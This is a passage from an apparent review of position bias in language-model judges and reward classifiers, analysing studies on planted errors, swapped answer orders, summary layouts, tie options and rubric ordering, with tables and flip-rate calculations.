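Huang and colleagues connect GPT-4o's weakness in the middle with the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information from the middle of a long input less effectively. They suggest that the classifier's position bias comes from its training. The two inputs in a training pair begin with the same instruction and differ only in the response that follows, so the classifier may learn to focus on the later part of its input.

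This would explain why a classifier gives little weight to the instruction. It doesn't so easily explain why the classifier does better at the end of a response than at the start, because two training responses usually differ from their first sentences onwards. The explanation works if the classifier has learned to rely mainly on roughly the second half of its input, wherever the response begins. When a short instruction precedes an 8,000-token response, the first half of the input is mostly response, so errors early in the response would get less weight. Training a classifier on pairs that differ only in their opening paragraphs would test this. Another possible cause is that such classifiers usually compute their score at the last token, which is closest to the late errors.

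The team divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained models on each. Length made little difference to the classifiers, while the generative judges tended to do better after training on longer responses. This fits the results for length but doesn't test the explanation for position, because the groups did not differ in where the two responses diverged.

GPT-4o's accuracy can also depend on how it gave its verdicts, which Huang and colleagues don't specify for this test. On the main benchmark, its accuracy was 60.9% when it picked the best response and 41.1% when it scored each response separately. Generative judges often gave good and bad responses the same score, and the team counted these ties as wrong. A judge that overlooks an error will still be right about half the time if it has to pick one of the two copies, but it will always be marked wrong if it gives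 them equal scores.

The test records only which copy the classifier prefers, so it measures only the weight given to early content. A classifier that prefers the copy with an early error may have accepted the false sentence, as in early-sentence bias, or detected the error and given it too little weight. In reinforcement learning, either would make the reward penalize mistakes in the opening paragraphs less than mistakes at the end.

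### When the judge has to point to the error

A more direct way to test whether judges overlook early errors is to ask them which sentences are wrong. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, containing 4,123 planted errors. Some errors are obvious, such as a date of 30 February. Others require the judge to compare distant passages, such as a growth rate in the text that differs from the one in a table. To get credit, the judge must quote the wrong sentence and name the type of error.

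The team divided each document into three parts and reported detection for nine model set-ups, six of which are in the table. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Judge | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 7.8% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 13.0% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 9.3% | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 22.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% |
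| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.7% |

Evaluators detected errors better at the end of a response than at the beginning in eight of the nine set-ups, though sometimes only slightly. Detection was worst in the middle in six set-ups. Qwen3-14B's detection at the beginning more than doubled with thinking, but its detection in the middle barely changed.

These figures are weaker evidence about position than the planted-error test, because He and colleagues did not move the same error to different places. Different parts of a financial document may contain different types of error, and some types are much harder to find. The percentages also can't be the share of all errors in each part that a model found, because Qwen3-14B with thinking found 37.5% of the errors overall, more than its figure for any of the three parts. The table must cover only some of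 the errors or use another measure, so the comparison within each row is more useful than the percentages themselves.

Even so, the results suggest that judges overlook more errors at the start of a document than at the end. This resembles early-sentence bias, but these judges were searching a whole document for errors, whereas the judges in the caption experiments gave high scores to sentences they were asked about individually.

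Judges can also be too suspicious of early text. *C2-Faith* (2026) asked judges to find a bad step planted in a chain of reasoning, and they tended to name a step before the real one. The average error was 0.82 steps for GPT-4.1, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.20 for o4-mini. The bad steps were in the middle of the chains, so the judges could have erred in either direction. This is likely because judges name the first suspicious step they reach and don't check the rest.

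This is the reverse of early-sentence bias, since the judge marks a sound early step as wrong. However, the averages cover only cases where the judge had already detected that something was wrong. A judge could accept early sentences too readily in general and still mark the wrong one in these cases.

### Statements before and after a reasoning chain

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read this chain along with the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studies how the chain affects the verdict. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of its own. The pass rate is the share of answers that received "certain".

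Showing the reasoning chain made weaker judges accept far more wrong answers. In one experiment, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions were correct. As a judge, the same model passed 57.8% of the answers without the chain and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, and its pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. But more polished reasoning misled even strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and chains, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6%, although only 46.4% of the answers were correct.

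To test position, Tu and colleagues added four general-knowledge statements, unrelated to the question, before or after the chain. The statements were true in one version (for example, that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days) and false in another (once every 100 days). The answer itself did not change.

| Judge | No statements | True, before | True, after | False, before | False, after |
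|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The pass rate was lower for every judge when the statements came before the chain, although the difference was tiny for Llama3-8B. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who distrusts everything after a mistake at the start, but doesn't discount the earlier steps because of a mistake at the end.

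However, most of the difference comes from the added statements being irrelevant, not from their being false. True statements before the chain lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by 30 points, and making them false lowered it by another 13.4. After the chain, true statements lowered it by 5 points, and making them false lowered it by another 9.8. Averaged over the six judges, replacing true statements with false ones lowered the pass rate by 2.5 points before the chain and 4.2 points after it. The judges reacted much more strongly to an irrelevant opening than to an irrelevant ending, but on average they didn't give false claims more weight at the start.

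The false version may also be milder than its label suggests. As printed in the appendix, the text labelled entirely false still correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean, while the text labelled as having three false statements calls it the smallest. The two labels may have been swapped.

A lower pass rate isn't necessarily better. In this experiment, 44.8% of the answers were correct. With false statements before the chain, Qwen3-8B passed 47.6%, which is close to that share, but the statements contain no information about which answers are correct. GPT-4o passed 18.4%, so at least 26 of every 100 answers were correct but didn't pass.

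These results concern the weight of early content, because the judge gave one verdict on the answer after reading everything. Aksoy and colleagues also tested this, but they altered a sentence that belonged to the document instead of inserting an irrelevant one. With the original sentences around it, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 lowered their similarity scores by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points more, respectively, when the alteration was in the first half. The difference was about one point at most for the other five models. Heavy weight on the opening is therefore common in some tests and models but isn't a general property of judges, and the Skywork classifier did the opposite.

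### One good answer among a hundred

A judge's prompt can also become long because it contains many candidates. *Ada-LEval* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, using programming questions from Stack Overflow. The model had to find the answer that the person asking had accepted, among other answers to the same question and to similar ones. A 16,000-token prompt contained around 100 wrong candidates.

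The team kept the candidates the same and moved the accepted answer to the front, middle or rear slot. This changed the position of a whole answer, whereas a planted error moves within one response.

| Judge | Accepted answer | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Front | 76.5% | 86.5% | 82.0% |
| | Middle | 74.5% | 60.0% | 38.5% |
| | Rear | 57.5% | 44.0% | 26.5% |
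| Claude-2 | Front | 34.0% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| | Middle | 49.0% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| | Rear | 59.0% | 26.0% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | Front | 52.5% | 58.6% | 11.8% |
| | Middle | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| | Rear | 34.2% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate at every length when the accepted answer came first, but its accuracy fell by more than half when that answer came last. A model that always picked the first candidate would score 100% when the accepted answer came first and 0% otherwise. Vicuna-13B came close to this at 8,000 tokens, scoring 81.7% with the accepted answer first, 0.5% with it in the middle and 0% with it last.

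Claude-2 was the exception. It did best with the answer at the rear at four of the five lengths tested, but at 8,000 tokens it scored 50.0% with the answer at the front and 11.0% with it at the rear. Claude-2 may have produced some of this irregularity by copying the worked example in the prompt, whose answer it repeated in 42.5% of cases in the main experiment at that length. If the example happened to name the first candidate, copying it would look like a preference for the front.

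All of these models are now old. Wang, Duan and colleagues lengthened the prompt by adding candidates, which also makes the choice harder. The results don't show what happens with only two candidates, each several pages long.

### Long documents in both orders

Chen and colleagues ran that experiment as part of LongJudgeBench, a collection of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other long outputs with human verdicts. Its outputs average about 9,250 tokens, but the swap test covers only the two pairwise sets, which are shorter. One has 263 pairs of creative texts averaging about 3,500 tokens, with half of the texts under 2,200. The other has 90 pairs of medical reviews averaging about 4,800 tokens.

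The flip rate on creative writing ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge picking at random would flip half the pairs on average, so GPT-4o-mini must have strongly favoured one slot or the other on most of them. Chen and colleagues don't report which slot the judges favoured.

GPT-4o-mini had flipped its verdict on only 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs in Norman and colleagues' audit. The length of the texts is one possible reason for the increase, but the choice of pairs may also contribute. The creative pairs match in length and contain no grammatical or factual errors, so the judge has to decide by style, originality and emotional effect. Earlier experiments found that verdicts flip most often when the judge detects little difference in quality.

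The evidence on length itself is indirect. Chen and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judges in each. Accuracy on creative writing did not fall as the texts got longer, and for some judges it rose. More flips would normally pull accuracy towards 50%, so these results give no sign that longer texts caused more flips. Comparing flip rates between the groups would test this more directly.

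### How the flip rate limits accuracy

To reduce position bias, Chen and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy over the two orders. A simple formula relates this average to the flip rate.

Suppose that one text in each pair is better, according to the human verdict, and that the judge always has to pick one. On a flipped pair, the judge picks the same slot both times, so it is right exactly once. On a consistent pair, it picks the same text both times, so it is either right twice or wrong twice. If *f* is the flip rate and *a* is the share of consistent pairs that the judge gets right, then

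average accuracy = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*/2.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

average accuracy − 1/2 = (1 − *f*)(*a* − 1/2).

Flips therefore reduce a judge's advantage over guessing. They also limit its accuracy to at most 1 − *f*/2, which it reaches only if it is right on every consistent pair. For GPT-4o-mini, with a flip rate of 78.7%, the limit is about 61%.

Solving for *a* shows how good each judge was when the order didn't decide its verdict:

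| Judge | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Consistent pairs | Right | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 0.559 | 235 | 133 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16.0% | 0.616 | 221 | 141 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 0.591 | 216 | 132 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3% | 0.639 | 207 | 140 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 0.588 | 150 | 98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 0.527 | 142 | 78 | 0.55 |
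| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 0.584 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 0.511 | 56 | 31 | 0.55 |

The flip rates and accuracies come from Chen and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from them. The formula ignores ties, but the published figures in every row convert to whole numbers of pairs, as expected if there were no ties.

Kimi-K2.6 was far more consistent than GPT-4o-mini when the order was swapped. But on the pairs where each model gave the same verdict in both orders, Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the human preference only slightly more often, at 0.57 against 0.55. GPT-4o-mini had only 56 such pairs, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.68. Kimi-K2.6's figure is more certain because it had 235. It disagreed with the human preference on 102 of them, so a low flip rate does not guarantee accuracy.

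DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the opposite. Its average accuracy is only slightly above Kimi-K2.6's, but it was right on 72 of the 100 pairs where it was consistent. Someone who needed a small set of reliable preferences and could discard the rest might do better with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because a judge that flips so often is probably consistent only on the easier pairs. Comparing the two judges on the pairs where both were consistent would be fairer.

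If a developer runs both orders and tosses a coin whenever the verdicts conflict, the expected accuracy is (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*/2, the same as from a single call in a random order. The second call identifies the verdicts that depend on order, but doesn't make them more accurate. Averaging the judge's scores or probabilities across the two orders, where it gives them, can improve accuracy.

On the medical reviews, flip rates ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without thinking to 55.6% for GPT-5.2. The formula is only approximate here, because the human verdict can be a tie. GPT-5.2's average accuracy was 0.411, which is too low for flips alone to explain. If there were no ties, GPT-5.2 would have been right on about 30% of its consistent pairs. GPT-4o-mini had a similar flip rate, 48.9%, but an accuracy of 0.561.

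### Thinking and flips

Qwen3-32B is the only judge that Chen and colleagues tested with thinking both on and off. Thinking made its verdicts less stable, raising the flip rate from 16.0% to 21.3% on creative writing and from 21.1% to 37.8% on medical reviews. Accuracy still rose slightly on creative writing, from 0.616 to 0.639, but fell on medical reviews, from 0.567 to 0.544.

On creative writing, Qwen3-32B flipped more often with thinking but was also more accurate. Without thinking, it was right in both orders on 141 pairs, wrong in both on 80, and flipped on 42. With thinking, the counts were 140, 67 and 56. A flip is right in one of the two orders, so having 13 fewer pairs wrong in both and 14 more flips raised the accuracy averaged over the two orders.

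Thinking also had mixed effects on the rest of the benchmark. Averaged over the prompts, it raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 0.380 to 0.464 but lowered the average across all tasks from 0.576 to 0.525. In the financial documents of He and colleagues, by contrast, it raised Qwen3-14B's overall F1 score from 27.2% to 43.2%. Thinking may have helped more there than in choosing the better of two stories because a wrong date or total is something definite that a model can check.

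## News summaries, where the slot beside the article is favoured

A judge that compares two summaries usually also sees the source article, which can come before or after them. Zarei and colleagues tested both layouts. Their judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could shift their preference from the first slot to the second.

### The articles, the summaries and the judges

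The team collected 200 articles that the Guardian's science section published between July and October 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) each summarised every article, giving six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs in all.

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 judged every pair of summaries in both orders, with the article before the summaries and again with it after them. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. GPT-OSS-120b had written some of the summaries, but it rated them about as highly as the other judges did.

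### Making the summaries equally long

In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. A preference for length can hide a position effect, because a judge that picks the longer summary in both orders looks consistent in the swap test, even if it would have chosen by position between summaries of equal length.

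Length can also decide a verdict when little else separates two responses. Mikhailov and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that human annotators rated as tied but for which the judge named a winner, and found that the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of them.

Asking the models for a set number of words did not work well enough. The target was 10% of the article's length, give or take a tenth. Only 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts met it. For GLM-4.5-Air the figure was 7%, and its drafts were typically less than a quarter of the requested length. The team therefore used Divide-Verify-Refine, in which a program counts the words in each draft and reports the difference from the target, and the model revises until the length is right. Only 4 of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts.

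After length matching, the two summaries differed by about one word on average, and the longer one won 57% of comparisons. The flip rates below come from these matched summaries. Removing an obvious difference gives a judge less basis for choosing, so the rates probably overstate how often the same judges would flip on summaries of ordinary, uneven length.

### Which slot the judges favoured

The judges first had to choose a winner and could not declare a tie. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the net first-slot preference in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the judge favoured the second slot.

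| Judge | Article | Flip rate | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Net first-slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2% | 52% | 1% | +25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7% | 7% | 26% | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0% | 11% | 17% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9% | 10% | 36% | −12.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1% | 15% | 12% | +1.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6% | 8% | 40% | −15.9 |
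| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2% | 19% | 6% | +6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7% | 11% | 12% | −0.5 |

Flip rates ranged from 25% to 53% with the article first and from 24% to 49% with it last. Neither layout was better for every judge.

Models favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight settings. This is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after them. The pattern was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the article first, it chose the first slot in both orders of the summaries on 52% of pairs and the second slot on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Someone who tested only one layout would have concluded that DeepSeek-V3.1 had a primacy bias if the article came first, or a recency bias if it came last.

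The pattern is slightly less regular than the count of seven out of eight suggests. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b favoured the second slot by only 148 pairs to 136, a difference that chance could easily produce. The one exception is firmer, since GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot, away from the article, by 208 pairs to 128 when the article came first.

All four judges shifted towards the second slot when the article came last. The average of a judge's net preferences in the two layouts gives its general lean, and half the difference between them gives the layout effect. GPT-4o-mini had a general lean of 8.1 points towards the second slot and a layout effect of 4.7 points, so it favoured the second slot in both layouts. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a general lean of 8.2 points towards the first slot and a layout effect of 17.4 points, so it favoured the second slot only when the article came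 last.

Some of the flips are random variation. Zarei and colleagues ran identical prompts three times on 50 of the articles, with the article last. Between runs, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 4.1%, so nearly all of their flips depend on order. GPT-5-mini changed 12.8% and GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. Since GPT-OSS-120b's flip rate in these runs was between 21% and 26%, random variation could account for more than half of its flips. This also fits the nearly even split between its two slots.

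### Beside the article or in the middle

The favoured slot was next to the article, but it was also in the middle of the three texts. Summary A is in the middle in the order article, A, B, and summary B is in the middle in the order A, B, article. Judges may therefore have favoured the summary beside the article or avoided the one at the outer edge. Adding an unrelated text at the far end (article, A, B, unrelated text) would distinguish these explanations, because both summaries would have text on either side but only A would be next to the article.

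One reason layout can matter is that most language models use causal attention, in which each word can draw only on the text before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order*, a 2026 study of multiple-choice questions, found that when answer options come before a passage, the model must process them without information from the passage, although it remembers the options just as well. Similarly, a judge that reads the article last has processed both summaries without it. But this affects both summaries alike, so it doesn't explain why the judge would prefer the one nearer the article.

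Small changes to the prompt can also override the preference for the slot beside the article. When Zarei and colleagues added the option to answer "Equal" and put the article last, GPT-4o-mini chose "Equal" in only 0.5% of its verdicts, but the share of verdicts for the first slot rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. The model therefore favoured the summary further from the article.

The pattern was also weaker when judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria and could declare ties, with the slot next to the article receiving more verdicts than the other in five of eight settings. For example, when the article came first, GPT-5-mini gave 7.5% of its verdicts to the first slot, beside the article, and 22.3% to the second. But all four judges still shifted towards the second slot when the article was moved to the end.

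The SummEval experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers an independent check, because their prompt also put a news article before two summaries. All three of their judges favoured the second slot, away from the article. The two studies differ in more than their judges, since Zhang and colleagues allowed ties and did not match the summaries for length. However, GPT-4o-mini, the only judge used in both studies, favoured the second slot in both when the article came first. The layout of the prompt therefore influences which slot a judge favours, but judges do not always favour the summary beside the article.

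### Position as a fallback

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. Matching the lengths removed the easiest difference between the summaries, and the judge still had to choose one. This would fit the earlier finding that verdicts flip most often when two answers are close in quality.

If this is right, one might expect flips mainly on pairs of very similar summaries. The team measured similarity by comparing the summaries' embeddings and by comparing diagrams of who does what to whom in each summary. Flipped pairs were barely more similar than consistent pairs on either measure. With embeddings, flipped pairs scored 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. With diagrams, the scores were 0.375 and 0.371, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations.

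The paper concludes that nearly all the pairs were so close that position could decide any of them. That is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because a clear difference in similarity would also have supported it.

The pooled averages also mask differences between settings. In the three settings with flip rates above 45%, flipped pairs were more similar by 0.017 to 0.020 on the first measure, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. In the other five settings, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.007. So where position had the strongest effect, flips were somewhat more common among similar summaries, as the fallback explanation predicts.

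Similar wording is a poor guide to similar quality. One of two nearly identical summaries can get a key number wrong, and two very different summaries can be equally good. Human quality ratings would be a better test, but the study has none.

Other studies give mixed support to the fallback explanation. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which compared machine-written summaries with human ones, found more position bias when the two were more alike.

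A more direct test is to show a judge the same answer twice. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,000 such comparisons with three judges that could declare a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie in 95.8% of them and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6%, but Nemotron-3-Nano did so in only 42.3% and strongly favoured the first slot in the rest. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie every time they saw identical answers.

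Most of these judges therefore don't favour a position when the two answers are identical and ties are allowed. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both tended to favour the second slot when Gondara and colleagues ran 500 ordinary comparisons in both orders. The models may have detected a difference between the answers without being able to tell which was better. Identical text is easy to recognise, so a harder and more useful test would use differently worded answers that people rate as equally good.

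A simpler possible explanation for flips on close pairs is that one slot has a small, constant advantage, which would also change only the close verdicts. The judge's probabilities could distinguish the two explanations, because a constant advantage would shift the log-odds equally for all pairs, while a fallback on position would have less effect as the quality gap grew.

### Why an "equal" option often made things worse

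If judges use position because they have to choose, letting them answer "Equal" should reduce the bias. Zarei and colleagues tested this option alone and with written reflection. They adapted the reflection method from *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing models' values, where it reduced almost every measure of judge bias.

In this method, the judge first assesses each summary separately for consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then sees both summaries with both assessments and picks a winner or declares a tie on each criterion. The judge writes each assessment once and reuses it when the summaries swap places, so their order can't affect the assessments.

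The team measured total disagreement, which is the flip rate plus the share of pairs that the judge called equal in only one order. The table compares four versions of the prompt. "Both remedies" means reflection and judging by criterion with an "Equal" option.

| Judge | Article | Overall choice | Overall choice, with "Equal" | By criterion, no remedy | By criterion, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
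| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0% | 37.7% | 73.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9% | 42.8% | 82.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1% | 39.2% | 40.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6% | 57.2% | 49.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7% | 31.4% | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2% | 69.8% | 40.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7% | 30.8% | 37.5% | 13.0% |

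Adding only the "Equal" option to the overall choice raised disagreement in six of the eight settings, mainly because judges often called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the flip rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were ties in only one order.

Part of this increase comes from adding a third possible answer, which creates more ways to disagree. A judge choosing at random disagrees with itself on half of all pairs when it has two options, and on two thirds when it has three. A tie in only one order is also a milder problem than a flip, where the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders. The flip rate itself fell in seven of the eight settings.

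DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved differently. With the article first, it chose "Equal" for only one of the 1,200 pairs, but mentioning the option strengthened its preference for the first slot and raised its flip rate from 53.2% to 69.8%. The study doesn't show why this happened.

### What both remedies achieved together

Zarei and colleagues report that the two remedies together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging by criterion without either remedy. The last two columns of the table show these two conditions.

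That is a poor starting point for some judges, because splitting the verdict into four criteria had itself raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 45.9% to 82.2%, far above the 50% limit that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives for random errors alone.

The ordinary overall choice is a more useful baseline for anyone deciding whether to adopt the method. Compared with that baseline, the two remedies reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%.

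The two remedies worked better together than alone. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, the "Equal" option alone lowered disagreement by criterion from 82.2% to 61.1%, and reflection alone lowered it to 63.2%. Together they lowered it to 36.4%. This is probably because reflection helps a judge detect when two summaries are equal, such as in fluency, but that is of little use if the judge must still pick one. With the "Equal" option, it can give the same answer in both orders.

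The results for separate criteria fit this account. With both remedies, median disagreement was 4.0% for fluency and 10.3% for coherence, where judges mostly declared ties. It was 15.3% for consistency with the article and 42.7% for informativeness, which requires the judge to decide which facts matter most.

The overall figures are therefore low partly because they include criteria on which the summaries hardly differed. In six of the eight settings, the disagreement rate on informativeness alone, with both remedies applied, was higher than the flip rate for the ordinary overall choice. Most of this disagreement came from pairs judged a tie in only one order, and flips on informativeness ranged from 7.3% to 24.3%.

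### The cost in decided winners

With both reflection and an "Equal" option, judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, counting each criterion separately, and declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67%. With reflection but no "Equal" option, they named the same winner in both orders in 37% to 73%. The comparison prompt told judges to use ties sparingly, but with reflection they still answered "Equal" in 63% to 74% of individual verdicts.

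The remaining winners were not always reliable. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot, and so a different summary, 42% of the time with the article first and 51% with the article last. For this judge, the remedies mainly replaced flips with ties, and its remaining choices were about as inconsistent as random picks. The figures for GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 were between 7% and 21%, so their remaining choices were much more stable.

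Whether so many ties are a loss depends on whether the summaries were equally good. Zhao and colleagues show that a model can declare ties between answers that are not. They built 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion, but one answer in each pair left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence and had citation-style formatting. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the complete answer when asked simply for the better one. When the prompt told it to put correctness first and ignore presentation, it chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie in the rest.

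Zarei and colleagues did not compare their judges' verdicts with human preferences. Their remedies made the judges more consistent, but it is unclear whether people would also have called the tied summaries equal or picked the same winners in the other comparisons.

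## Position effects when one answer is scored at a time

When a judge scores each answer alone, the answer has no first or second position. Prometheus, a judge with 13 billion parameters, works this way, writing a critique of one answer and then scoring it from 1 to 5. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) concluded that "there exists no position bias" because the judge never compares answers, but they did not test this.

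A prompt with a single answer has no competing answer slots, but its contents still have an order. The Prometheus prompt, for example, always describes the scores from Score 1 to Score 5. The conversation may also contain earlier answers and verdicts. Judges given caption sentences one at a time still gave higher scores to those from the start of a caption.

### The rubric as a list of options

A rubric describes what an answer must be like to earn each score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats these descriptions as the options in a multiple-choice question and tests whether judges favour options in certain positions.

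Six open models scored stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5, using a prompt modelled on the Prometheus one. Each model scored each text ten times, with the descriptions of the five scores in a different order each time. Five of the orders were rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other five were rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so each score appeared in each position twice. A model that ignored the order would give a text the same score all ten times, so it would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts.

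| Judge | Chose first option | Chose last option | Spread of position term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |

The percentages are for the summaries in SummEval, and the last column averages four datasets. Gemma-3-27B chose the last option nearly three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first. Each of these two judges kept the same direction of bias on all four datasets, as did Qwen3.5-27B. The other three changed direction between datasets. The reversals were under half a percentage point for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-9B, but Gemma-3-12B chose the last option more often than the first on three datasets and clearly less often on the fourth.

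### Separating position from generosity

In the usual order, Score 5 always comes last. A judge that gives many 5s may be generous, or it may favour the last place in the list. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choices among several options. The chance that the judge gives a particular score is proportional to

e^(*γ* + *β* + *α*).

Here *γ* is how well the judge thinks the score fits this answer, *β* is the judge's tendency to give that score regardless of the answer, and *α* is the effect of the score's position in the list. With a fixed order, each score always appears in the same position, so the data determine only the sum of *β* and *α*. Reordering the list lets us estimate them separately, just as swapping two answers separates their quality from the advantage of being first.

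The spread in the table is the standard deviation of *α* across the five positions. If two scores fit an answer equally well but one is in a position whose *α* is higher by this amount, GPT-OSS-120B would choose that score over the other 54% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B would do so 67% of the time. Leaving out *α* made the statistical model fit significantly worse in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, all except GPT-OSS-120B on stories.

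Changing the prompt had limited benefit. An instruction to ignore the order reduced the average spread by only 1%. Writing the descriptions as prose instead of a list increased the spread by 21%, so the list format isn't the cause. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the spread by 34%.

### What reordering the rubric achieves

Averaging the scores over the ten balanced orders largely cancels the position term, much as order permutation does for whole answers. Compared with ten scorings in the usual order, this average raised correlation with human ratings by up to 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B improved detectably on both datasets that had human ratings, and the other four judges each did so on one.

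Removing the bias may not have caused the improvement. At temperature zero, ten readings in the same order are nearly identical, so their average is usually close to a whole number. Ten different orders can produce an average such as 3.4, which separates answers more finely. At a higher temperature, Qwen3.5-9B's correlation on stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias did not fall. A fairer test would compare ten different orders with ten varied readings in the usual order.

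Exact balance doesn't seem to matter much, since ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders.

On 15% to 41% of prompts, reordering also changed which of four candidates scored highest. Ties probably explain some of these changes, because whole-number scores often tie candidates that an average over ten orders can separate. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest position bias, but its top candidate still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

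When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its position in the list. For Qwen3.5-9B, moving one SummEval criterion from its lowest-scoring position to its highest-scoring one raised its average score by 0.80 points out of 5. The judge writes the scores one after another, so the shift could come from the scores it has already written or from the order of the list itself.

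### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

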